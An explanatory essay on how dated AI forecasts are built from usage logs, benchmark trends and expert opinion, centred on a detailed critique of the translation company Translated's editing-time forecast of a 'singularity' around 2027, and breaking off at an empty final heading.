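# Forecasting the year of an AI milestone: usage data, measured trends and expert judgement

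## What is a dated AI forecast, and what can it be built from?

A dated AI forecast is a claim that artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning a stated level of ability or use, by a particular year. Some forecasts get the year by extending a curve fitted to data. In 2022, the translation company Translated, in *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, extended a downward trend in editing times until it reached one second per word, several years ahead. Other forecasts rely on a person's judgement. In November 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

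The research institute Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its review of published forecasts. It separates model-based forecasts, which use an explicit model with estimated parameters, from judgement-based ones, in which a person or group gives a date without such a model. The two kinds overlap, because people who forecast from judgement have often studied the models first, and people who build models also rely on judgement.

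### Five choices behind a calculated year

The usual method is to select an indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and solve for the date at which it crosses a threshold (Costa 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*). The forecaster has to choose a milestone, a proxy measure (a quantity that stands in for the ability of interest), a threshold (the value at which the milestone counts as reached), a span of past data, and a curve to fit to it. The forecaster could usually have made each of these choices differently.

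People who seem to disagree about dates have sometimes just picked different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when an ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is in widely used products, and when it shows up in productivity or labour markets. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

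Forecasters need a proxy measure because they cannot measure "ability" directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, which other people can criticise and improve, although it looks like a physical quantity on a chart and the *New York Times* has compared its rise to Moore's law.

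METR (2026) set the threshold at 167 working hours, about a month of work, and got 2030. A month is a sensible round number, but so is a year, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them.

The span of data matters because AI has not improved at a steady pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, deliberately starts a forecast at the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The paper calls this choice "in some sense maximally pessimistic".

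Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, where METR had fitted an exponential. The S-curve fitted the points more closely, as expected of a curve with one more adjustable number, and its inflection, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They presented this as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are, not as their own forecast. METR objects that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The evidence so far favours METR. Sarma and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the S-curve's data, came out above the exponential trend.

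More elaborate models have more places where judgement can enter. In 2023 Epoch AI built one, the Direct Approach, to estimate when there will be enough computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several of its inputs come from an internal poll. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then ran the same model with numbers from a 2022 forecasting tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions) and 89 experts.

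| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency (powers of ten per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run ($ million) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The equations are identical in all three columns, and the answer moves by 29 years. Nor did the forecasters believe the output. With their own inputs the model gave a chance of transformative AI by 2070 of 53% for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. When the organisers asked outright, the answers were 3.75% and 16%. (The question used a different definition, a year in which world output beats its previous record by more than 15%, so some of the gap may come from that.)

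Choosing a model's structure also takes judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), modelling improvements moved the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence had. METR notes that one parameter in the project's forecasts, which sets how sharply growth departs from a plain exponential, can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter.

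### The arithmetic

For a measure that changes by the same amount every year, the calculated year is

date = t0 + (threshold − current value) / slope

where t0 is the date of the current value and the slope is the change per year. Suppose an insurer finds, at the start of 2026, that its clerks need 8 minutes on average to check a letter drafted by AI. The time has been falling by 1.5 minutes a year, and checking a colleague's letter takes 2 minutes. Then (2 − 8) / (−1.5) = 4, and the line reaches the threshold at the start of 2030. The same line reaches zero in the spring of 2031 and goes negative after that, so it cannot hold for ever, and whether it will still hold in 2029 is a fair question.

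For a measure that doubles in a fixed time, the formula is

date = t0 + doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to go. Say a coding agent manages 3-hour tasks at the start of 2026, the length doubles every six months, and the threshold is 96 hours. The ratio is 32, which is five doublings, so the date is 30 months off, in mid-2028. Raising the threshold to 192 hours adds only one more doubling, or six months. If the doubling time is really nine months, though, the original threshold slips to October 2029. A badly chosen threshold does less damage here than a badly measured doubling time, which multiplies the whole wait.

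Now suppose the six-month figure rested on just two measurements, 1.5 hours in mid-2025 and 3 hours at the start of 2026. A straight line passes through those two points exactly as well. It rises by three hours a year and gets to 96 hours in 2057. With more points the gap between curves usually narrows over the past, but it can stay wide over the future. (The "current value" should also be the height of the fitted curve at t0. The latest observation may have been a lucky one.)

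### Usage data, test data and opinion data

Usage data are the records produced when people do ordinary work with a system. They show what people did on tasks they cared about, and the datasets can be very large. Translated drew on over two billion edits, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent. But nobody controls who uses the system, for which tasks, or with which tools.

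Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates this problem. It tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. An exponential through those two values would reach a full eight-hour day in early 2027, but the figure began to fall in mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons, neither related to the model: the user base doubled by mid-February, and people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was odd too, because it continued smoothly across new model releases, when a pure measure of capability should have jumped.

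Test data come from tasks that someone sets under fixed conditions. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and then runs each model six times on each task. Because METR knows roughly how hard a task is for people, a change in the score is easier to attribute to the model. But the tasks are less realistic because, unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Test data also depend on judgement. For example, METR averages the human times with a geometric mean, and using an arithmetic mean instead would raise them by about 25%.

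The two kinds of record can give very different numbers for the same system. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, measured by the time a person would need for the task. The longest stretches in Anthropic's logs were about 42 minutes, measured by how long the software ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Because the two figures measure different things, neither can be used to correct the other.

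Opinion data record what people believed on a given date in answer to a particular question. They can cover topics that logs and tests don't, such as AGI, but they don't measure the AI itself. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, even though the first kind of machine could presumably do all the work there is.

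### Why more records do not remove bias

A larger dataset reduces sampling error but not bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which cases were recorded. It shrinks with the square root of the number of independent records, so a hundred times as many records reduce it to a tenth. Bias is a systematic difference between the recorded cases and the ones the forecaster wants to know about. If a company logs only its fastest translators, more records will give a more precise estimate of their average speed, but that average will still be higher than the average for all its translators.

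Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues documented this in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, which checked surveys from 2021 against official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points in May, while a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, tracked the official figures well. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey had become about as accurate as a simple random sample of ten people, even though its margin of error was too small to see on the chart.

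A constant bias doesn't alter the slope of a trend, but it still shifts the forecast date. If the insurer's records come from clerks who are half a minute faster than the rest, its forecast comes out four months early. A bias can also change over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error had been only a few points in January, so estimates of the change over those months based on the survey would also have been wrong.

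### A single year, a median and a distribution

The insurer's calculation gives a single year, with no indication of how far off it might be. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. A full probability distribution gives a probability for every year. The current version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, with revised inputs, has a median of 2029, but its 10% point is 2025 and its 90% point is 2084, a spread that the median alone doesn't show. Epoch AI adds that the output is not its researchers' overall view.

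Forecasters can also give the mode, the single most likely year. It often falls before the median, because a milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive in the past but may well take decades. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, in April 2025. Several newspapers later reported a delay after comparing the project's old modal year with the output of its new model when every parameter is set to its median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, but the newspapers were comparing two different statistics.

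### When a date can be right or wrong

These numbers can be checked only if people can tell whether the milestone has arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Elon Musk has been arguing the same since January. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replies that "we just are not actually there yet". They may agree on most of the facts but define the singularity differently. One commentator in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* says a gentle singularity, with AI steadily reshaping work and research, may be under way, but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Whether "singularity by 2026" came true depends on which of the two the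 forecaster meant.

AGI has the same problem. Kahn (2026) observes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that the term has no universally accepted definition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, contrary to recent research papers. He repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

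"Human level" is imprecise unless the forecaster specifies which humans. Some of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best professionals in each field. Forecasters need to specify the conditions even for a test score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would be true or false depending on the software connecting the model to the test.

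A checkable definition therefore has to specify the measure, the conditions, the comparison group and the threshold, which also makes it narrower. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms need criteria someone can verify, and that narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the platforms' dates for "AGI" probably come out earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Translated also chose a narrow, checkable definition. It defines the singularity as the point at which a top professional takes no longer to check a machine translation than to check a colleague's. Anyone could test this by timing translators, but it has little to do with what Altman and Musk are talking about.

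## How did a translation company calculate a year for the singularity, and do its records support it?

Translated, the Rome company behind the 2022 forecast, sells machine translation, human translation and a combination of the two. Its freelancers use Matecat, a web-based program that shows them a machine-made draft of each sentence and records how long they take to check and correct it. According to Translated, the two billion edits came from 136,000 freelancers. Its chief executive and co-founder, Marco Trombetti, previewed the forecast at a machine translation conference in Orlando in September 2022.

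The measure, Time to Edit (TTE), is the time a translator spends on a segment of text, usually a sentence, divided by the number of words in the source. A translator who spends 40 seconds on a 20-word sentence has a TTE of two seconds. Trombetti prefers TTE to automatic scores such as BLEU, which compare the wording of a machine translation with that of a reference translation. He told the trade publication Slator (2022) that an awkward sentence may take a long time to approve even if it needs no correction, and that a one-letter correction can take a lot of thought. Editing time includes this effort, which a count of changed words misses.

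From 2014 on, the average fell in what Translated called a "surprisingly linear" trend. Trombetti said the one-second threshold is about the time per word that a translator needs to approve a perfect translation without edits. In its report, the company gave no exact year when the average would cross that threshold.

### Redoing the sum

Translated published its trend as a chart, but the two values needed for the sum are in TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Top translators needed around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. So

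(3.5 − 2) / 7 = 0.214 seconds a year

(2 − 1) / 0.214 = 4.7 years

Counted from the middle of 2022, that is early 2027. The inputs are rounded, so the date could shift by several months. If the true averages were 3.45 and 2.05, it would be autumn 2027, and if they were 3.55 and 1.95, it would be late summer 2026.

The company and the press gave several other dates. Translated's *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, a press release of 13 December 2022, put the event "about six years" away, at the end of 2028. The same month Trombetti told Slator that productivity could double "in the next five years or so", and TNW also wrote of around five years. Warner's *The Great Gap*, in the magazine *MultiLingual*, gave 2028, and Silvio Gulizia, Translated's head of content, told Warner it might be 2027 or not until 2029. Futurism, citing *Popular Mechanics*, gave seven years, or 2030. All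 these dates come from the same chart. The range from 2027 to 2029 is about what one would expect if people read the crossing point off the chart and rounded it. Seven years is harder to explain because it requires a slope of 0.14 seconds a year, a third less than the published values give.

Some of the published numbers contradict each other. Warner's news item, *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, puts TTE at around three seconds in 2017 and just over two in 2022, falling by "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year". At that rate, TTE would take nearly another decade to reach the one-second threshold, yet the same item gives 2027 or 2028. The stated rate is probably a slip, since a fall from three seconds to two in five years is 0.2 seconds a year. In the Slator interview, Trombetti gives a figure of 4.55 seconds for 2007. A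 line from there to two seconds in 2022 reaches one second in mid-2028, which matches the press release. But Translated standardised TTE only in 2011, and it is unclear what anyone was timing in 2007.

In March 2026, OKdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* still put TTE at about two seconds "today", although the company's trend line would have put it at 1.2 seconds by then. Either TTE stopped falling soon after 2022 or the newspaper repeated an old number, which seems more likely because the article's other editing times are also those of 2022. A more recent company page, Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, still claims a linear decline "for over a decade" and says that the singularity is approaching rapidly, but gives no value for TTE. Meanwhile, Lara Translate's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*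 charts the company's progress in errors per thousand words, and Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* judges its newest model by blind human evaluation.

This matters more now than in 2022 because the predicted date is close. The trend line is at 1.04 seconds at the end of 2026. One up-to-date average, calculated the same way as before, would largely settle whether the forecast was accurate.

### Other curves through the same two points

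Here are three curves that pass through 3.5 seconds in mid-2015 and 2 seconds in mid-2022, where t is the number of years since mid-2015.

| Curve | Formula (seconds per word) | Mid-2017 | End of 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 − 0.214t | 3.07 | 1.04 | Early 2027 |
| Exponential decay towards zero | 3.5 × e^(−0.080t) | 2.98 | 1.40 | 2031 |
| Exponential decay towards a floor of 1 second | 1 + 2.5 × e^(−0.131t) | 2.92 | 1.55 | Never (1.1 seconds in about 2040) |

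On the middle curve, TTE falls by just under 8% every year. On the last curve, the part of TTE above one second shrinks by about 12% a year, so the average approaches the one-second threshold but never reaches it.

Warner's "around three seconds" for 2017 fits all three. Between 2015 and 2022, the line and the floor curve differ by at most 0.17 seconds, at the midpoint. Choosing among the three would require the full series and an estimate of how much it fluctuates. Translated has the series and reports that the points appear to follow a straight line, which is some evidence against the two bent curves. It is hard to tell how strong that evidence is from the chart, in which Slator's interviewer noticed "a little bit of ups and downs".

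There is also a reason to expect a bend that has nothing to do with the fit. Like the insurer's line, this one cannot hold for ever: it gets to zero in late 2031. If one second is what a perfect translation takes, an average of one second means that nobody is spending any extra time on any sentence. The last few tenths of a second therefore consist of the hardest sentences, and those may well take longest to go away. A curve with a floor describes that better than a line does. (A forecaster could reply that 1.1 seconds is close enough to count. On the line, accepting 1.1 brings the date forward by less than six months. On the floor curve it turns "never" into 2040.)

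### Does progress have to slow down?

According to TNW, Translated had expected progress to slow near the threshold and was surprised when it didn't. Its "initial hypothesis" is that each further unit of progress takes a multiple of the resources needed for the one before, but the available resources also grow exponentially, so the two effects cancel out. For example, if removing each tenth of a second from TTE takes three times the resources of the previous tenth, and the available resources triple every six months, TTE will fall in a straight line, by a tenth of a second every six months. As evidence of the growth in resources, Translated pointed to computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% yearly increase in the number of words translated, and a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

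The hypothesis is coherent, but the company did not measure how fast the resources needed for further progress were growing. Without that measurement, the hypothesis can explain almost any steady decline after the fact.

Another language company, Logrus Global, objected at once. Trombetti had shown his chart at an industry event with the line extended to 2028. Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* draws a red curve over that chart, which flattens out above the threshold. The paper argues that the cost of improving an AI system grows exponentially as one tries to halve its error rate, so improvement must keep slowing and the singularity "may never be achieved". Its evidence is a comparison of two translation models that Logrus Global had fine-tuned. The model with 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.49 on hLEPOR, an automatic measure of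 quality, and the model with 4.7 billion scored only 0.60.

Whether rising resource needs flatten the curve also depends on how fast the available resources grow, which Logrus Global's argument leaves out. If each halving of the errors takes a fixed multiple of the resources the last one took, and the available resources grow exponentially, then errors halve at regular intervals. The middle curve in the table shows this case. It falls by fewer seconds each year but still reaches one second in 2031. The underlying disagreement between Translated and its critic is whether the resources needed grow by a constant multiple with each cut of a fixed number of seconds or with each cut of a fixed percentage.

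The hLEPOR scores aren't enough to settle this, because automatic scores predict editing time poorly. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, had 15 professionals edit English–Czech translations from 13 machine translation systems. A one-point rise in BLEU, another automatic score, went with 0.04 seconds more editing per word across all the systems, but half a second less among the best eight. The researchers warned against treating the second figure as a real effect, and concluded that the link between quality scores and editing time is weak.

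An experiment that measured time directly supports treating the fall in TTE as a constant percentage rather than a constant number of seconds. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks, each with the help of one of 13 language models or with none. Translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. At that rate, a tenfold increase cuts a TTE of 3.5 seconds by 0.38 seconds, a TTE of 2 seconds by 0.22, and a TTE of 1 second by 0.11. Halving TTE from two seconds to one would take six tenfold increases.

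Merali's rate also allows a rough check on the company's account of the past. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 11-fold in seven years. Multiplied by the 44-fold gain in efficiency, that is about a 500-fold increase, or 2.7 tenfold steps. At Merali's rate, this would lower TTE from 3.5 seconds to about 2.6, but the actual figure was 2. The calculation treats better algorithms as more computing power and applies a result for general language models to specialised translation engines. Still, it suggests that something besides the listed resources helped to lower the average.

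AI in general has not slowed as Logrus Global expected. The 2026 post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* notes that the time horizon of AI models on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast for 2026, from progress a bit slower than in 2025 to progress a good deal faster. Translated's computing resources have also kept growing. According to its *The Power of Languages*, the company used 1.2 million hours of processor time to train Lara, its newer translation model, and planned to use 20 million in 2025. At Merali's rate, this 17-fold increase would make translators about 15% faster. That would cut a TTE of two seconds by a quarter of a second, slightly more than the line requires in a year.

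So "AI progress must slow" is a poor reason to reject the forecast, and the floor on TTE is a better one. A time horizon can keep doubling because there are always longer tasks, but TTE can't fall below its floor, however good the engine gets. Trombetti seems to have had something like this in mind when he told *MultiLingual*, in *The approaching singularity*, that things might get more complex near the singularity and "maybe it will take more years".

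### Which edits counted

Translated's averages are lower than those from experiments. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019) timed professional translators working on banking and finance texts with machine suggestions. The translators produced 934 words an hour from German into French and 495 into Italian, or 3.9 and 7.3 seconds per word. The average for that year on Translated's trend line was about 2.6 seconds. Läubli and colleagues counted words in the translation, while Translated counted words in the source, but that makes only a small difference. Much of the gap must come from which translators and jobs Translated chose to include. The company publishes its filters, and they don't all move the predicted date in the same direction.

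Translated dropped every sentence that took more than ten seconds per word, reasoning that the translator had probably been interrupted or that the sentence was unusually complex. Some limit is necessary, since Zouhar and colleagues recorded one case of 1,482 seconds for a single word, but ten seconds is strict. Ten years earlier, *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, 2012) used a limit of 30 seconds per word, and even that removed 4.5% of the words.

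A genuine edit can take more than ten seconds if the draft is bad, and bad drafts were presumably more common in 2015 than in 2022. Suppose that the filter removed 8% of the words in 2015 and 4% in 2022, and that each of those words took 15 seconds. Putting them back raises the averages to 4.4 and 2.5 seconds. The average then falls faster than the published one, but from a higher starting point, and the line reaches one second about a year later. These percentages are invented, and others would make the shift smaller or larger. Zouhar and colleagues, who capped long pauses at ten seconds instead of deleting the sentence, report that the choice of filter significantly affected their results.

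**Languages.** The sample covers English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which Translated picked because they have a vast amount of data and "proven MT efficiency". If the company judged efficiency at the end of the period, it excluded any language in which the engines had stayed poor, so the trend it measured is steeper than the trend for translation as a whole. Trombetti limits the claim accordingly. He told TNW that it holds for the top ten languages and for texts of average complexity, and that the singularity may never come for some rare languages.

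Translated left out its biggest clients, for whom it runs highly customised engines and where time to edit (TTE) is "far better than average". This exclusion makes the calculated year later. It was sensible because, if these jobs had been included and their share of the work had grown, the average TTE would have fallen even if no engine had improved.

A translation memory is a store of earlier translations that a program searches for similar sentences. Translated counted only sentences without a match in the store. As the store grows, more of the routine sentences have a match and are excluded, so the remaining ones probably get harder from year to year. If so, the machines improved faster than the trend suggests.

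The translators chose their own engine. The data came from Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then from Google's neural system, and after 2018 increasingly from ModernMT, Translated's own engine, which nearly all the translators soon preferred. ModernMT is adaptive, which means it learns from each correction as the translator makes it. The trend therefore includes two one-time changes, from statistical to neural translation and from a general engine to one built for professionals. If these changes account for much of the 1.5-second improvement, the past trend is too steep to project forward, and the calculated year is too early.

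Translated answers that its data show no steps. It had expected a drop with each new type of model but found a smooth decline, probably because translators switched at times of their own choosing. That plausibly explains the smoothness, but it doesn't show that the gains from switching will recur, since a one-off gain spread over several years also looks like a steady trend. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the company's ModernMT product blog, also describes the progress as "highly dependent on the superior architecture" of ModernMT and not easily matched by public engines. If so, the chart's date applies more to one company's system than to machine translation in general.

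### An average without the perfect sentences

Translated removed every sentence that the translator left unedited, on the grounds that such sentences "don't provide information about TTE". This filter undermines the forecast more than any other because it leaves only edited sentences, while the threshold is the time it takes to approve a sentence that needs no editing.

This causes trouble near the end because a translator who edits a sentence has to read it first, at about one second per word, and then make the edit. In a 20-word sentence, a correction that takes four seconds adds 0.2 seconds per word. An average made up only of such sentences would level off at about 1.2 seconds per word, even if the engine got everything else right. On the line, TTE should have passed 1.2 seconds in spring 2026. The average could reach one second only if corrections took no time, or if people read the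 sentences they correct faster than those they approve.

Leaving out the unedited sentences also hides progress. Let p be the share of sentences that need an edit and E their average TTE. The average for all sentences is then

p × E + (1 − p) × 1

and it falls when E falls, but also when p does. Say that 90% of sentences needed an edit in 2015 and 60% in 2022. With the published values of E, the overall average went from 3.25 seconds to 1.6. A line through those two numbers reaches one second in early 2025, two years before the line for edited sentences. The shares are again made up, and the real ones are missing from Translated's report.

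E could even rise while the engine improves, because the easy sentences it learns to handle perfectly leave the sample and the difficult ones remain. This filter probably made machine translation's progress between 2015 and 2022 look slower than it was, and it should also make the measure stall before reaching the threshold. If an updated series showed TTE stuck at 1.3 seconds, nobody could tell from that alone whether machine translation had stopped improving.

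A second problem with the threshold is that Translated has described it inconsistently. Its report uses a colleague's translation "which doesn't require any editing" as the comparison, the press release uses the time translators spend *correcting* a colleague's work, and the ModernMT blog uses a colleague's work that "may or may not require editing". Translated says that about ten errors per thousand words remain after a top translator has edited a machine translation, or roughly one error in every five 20-word sentences. Checking a real colleague's work therefore takes longer than checking a perfect text, and a threshold based on it would be higher than one second. Each extra tenth of a second makes the forecast date five to six months earlier.

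In measurements from outside the company, the time needed to edit a human translation was much higher still. Zouhar and colleagues included a human translation among the machine translations without telling the editors which it was. The editors spent 3.17 seconds per word on it, less than on any of the machine translations, which took from 4.1 to 8.3 seconds. The machine translations therefore failed the colleague test, but the best one took less than a second more per word than the human translation.

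In a later stage of the same experiment, the result was reversed. A different group of 17 professionals reviewed texts, most of which had already been edited, but which included the unedited human translation and the unedited output of one machine system. The reviewers spent 5.31 seconds per word on the human text and 3.96 on the machine's. These times would have met the press release's description of the singularity in 2021. Yet the reviewers also marked the machine translation as having more serious errors, with an average severity of 0.83 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study is small and Czech is not one of Translated's six languages, so its times can't be applied to Translated's data. But it shows that checking human work can take far more than one second per word, and that equal checking times need not mean equal quality.

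### Better machines or faster translators?

TTE depends on the person as well as on the draft. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) compared translators at work and found that editing time varied with the translator, and that more edits did not necessarily mean more time. It attributed this to experience, working conditions and personal ability, and advised caution in using time as a measure of effort. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti had also found large differences in speed among their 12 translators. In a very large sample, such differences average out if the mix of people stays the same, but not if the people get faster over the years.

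There are reasons to think they might have. Translated assigns jobs using a ranking system, T-Rank, which weighs over 30 factors, including past performance. Trombetti told Slator that about 10,000 people produced 90 per cent of the data, so many of them must have had years of practice at correcting machine drafts. The industry also pays by the word, which rewards speed.

Besides the engine, Translated considered the influence of its editing tool, Matecat, and of the quality of the finished work, and called both negligible. Its case on the tool is fairly good. The company says changes to Matecat had an effect an order of magnitude smaller than TTE itself, and that the time translators spend on perfect translations has stayed stable. If Matecat had made it quicker to open, read and confirm a sentence, that time would have gone down. Trombetti's remarks to Slator support this too. He said that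 at 20 seconds a sentence, nearly every extra suggestion slows people down more than it helps.

"An order of magnitude smaller" could still mean 0.2 seconds, which is almost a full year of the trend. If Matecat accounts for 0.2 seconds of the 1.5-second drop, the engines account for 1.3, and the slope falls to 0.186 seconds a year. The trend then reaches one second in late 2027, about nine months later. That error is tolerable for a forecast of this kind, so calling Matecat's effect "negligible" is only a slight exaggeration.

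Translated says the number of errors in delivered work has not changed significantly. This addresses the suspicion that translators got faster by being less careful, but not the possibility that they got better at the job. The time they spent on perfect machine translations stayed stable, which suggests that they did not learn to read faster. They may still have become quicker at spotting and fixing an engine's typical mistakes, a skill that perfect translations don't test. Translated could have separated the translators' improvement from the machine's by timing its 2022 translators on a sample of its 2015 drafts. If they edited those drafts faster than translators had in 2015, the gain would have come from the people and their tools.

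### What outsiders can check

Anyone can redo the sum above and inspect Matecat, which has been open-source since 2014, but Translated has not released the records behind its estimate. It published a chart, a definition and a list of filters, without the data series or the number of sentences that each filter removed. The company's report gives the number of translators as 136,000, while Warner's feature gives 126,000. The 2012 paper that Trombetti co-wrote states what share of the words each filter removed, and Zouhar and colleagues put all of their data and code online. A company has better reasons than a university to keep client work private, but Translated could have published yearly averages without exposing any client.

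Translated had much to gain from the forecast. It sells the engine on which the trend depends, and about a year earlier it had raised 25 million dollars from investors. In a statement of 21 December 2022, Translated (2022) predicted that the singularity would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least a hundred times the demand for machine translation. The blog post on the singularity ends by recommending ModernMT to large companies. The desire for publicity may also explain why the company broadened its definition of the singularity. In a press release of 20 December, Translated (2022) described it as the point at which AI will equal human intelligence, a much larger claim than editing times can support.

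The company's numbers could still be right. It left large customers and unedited sentences out of the sample, and it would have kept both if it had only wanted an early date. Its commercial interest is still a reason to want four missing figures: the average TTE for each year up to 2026, the same average with unedited sentences included, the share of sentences that needed an edit, and a breakdown by engine. With the yearly averages, an outsider could tell the three curves in the table apart, because they now differ by as much as half a second.

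## Would translation as good as a professional's show that general AI had arrived?

Even if editing times reach one second per word on schedule, that result would still need interpreting. Translated called it a "singularity". To support the term, it wrote in its 2022 report that translation needs an accurate model of reality more than any other narrow kind of AI does, and that many researchers see solving translation as the closest thing to producing AGI.

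There is a reasonable argument that it would, because translators often need to understand what a text describes. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" well known as a test of machine understanding. In French a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so a translator has to choose between *il* and *elle* for "it". Grammar doesn't settle the choice, so the translator has to know that big things don't fit into small ones. If "big" becomes "small", the pronoun changes. Other sentences depend on knowledge of contract law, or knitting, or what a character in a novel is trying to hide, and no fixed list of facts could cover everything people write about. A machine that translated every text as well as a specialist in its subject would need roughly the knowledge of all those specialists, and their ability to draw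 inferences from it.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the same premise in 1960 to argue that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has found his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer could know this only if someone gave it a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy. Large language models now get such sentences right, after absorbing a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. He was probably right that good translation requires such knowledge, though wrong that computers couldn't acquire it.

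The term "AI-complete" is more recent. Histories usually credit it to the AI researcher Fanya Montalvo, in the 1980s. It describes a problem as hard as the whole of AI, so that a machine able to solve it could solve every other problem in AI too. It was modelled on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and every other problem with that property can be converted into it, so that a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all. Mathematicians prove this by showing how to do the conversion.

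Translation has no such proof, though a rough version is possible. The trophy sentence converts a question about sizes into a choice of pronoun, and in principle one could bury almost any question in a text this way. A machine that translated all such texts correctly would have to answer all the questions. (So would a human translator, and none can, which already makes "as good as a professional" a lower bar than "perfect".)

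But completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and TTE is an average over ordinary work. Many NP-complete problems are easy on the examples that come up in practice, and the text that customers send to a translation company doesn't usually contain pronouns that take reasoning to resolve. Suppose that one sentence in 200 needs real reasoning, that the engine gets half of those wrong, and that each mistake adds ten seconds per word to the editing time. The average over all sentences would rise by 0.025 seconds per word. In Translated's series it wouldn't rise at all, because the ten-second filter removes such sentences, even though they are the ones in which a lack of general intelligence would be easiest to see.

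### Small models that outscore professionals

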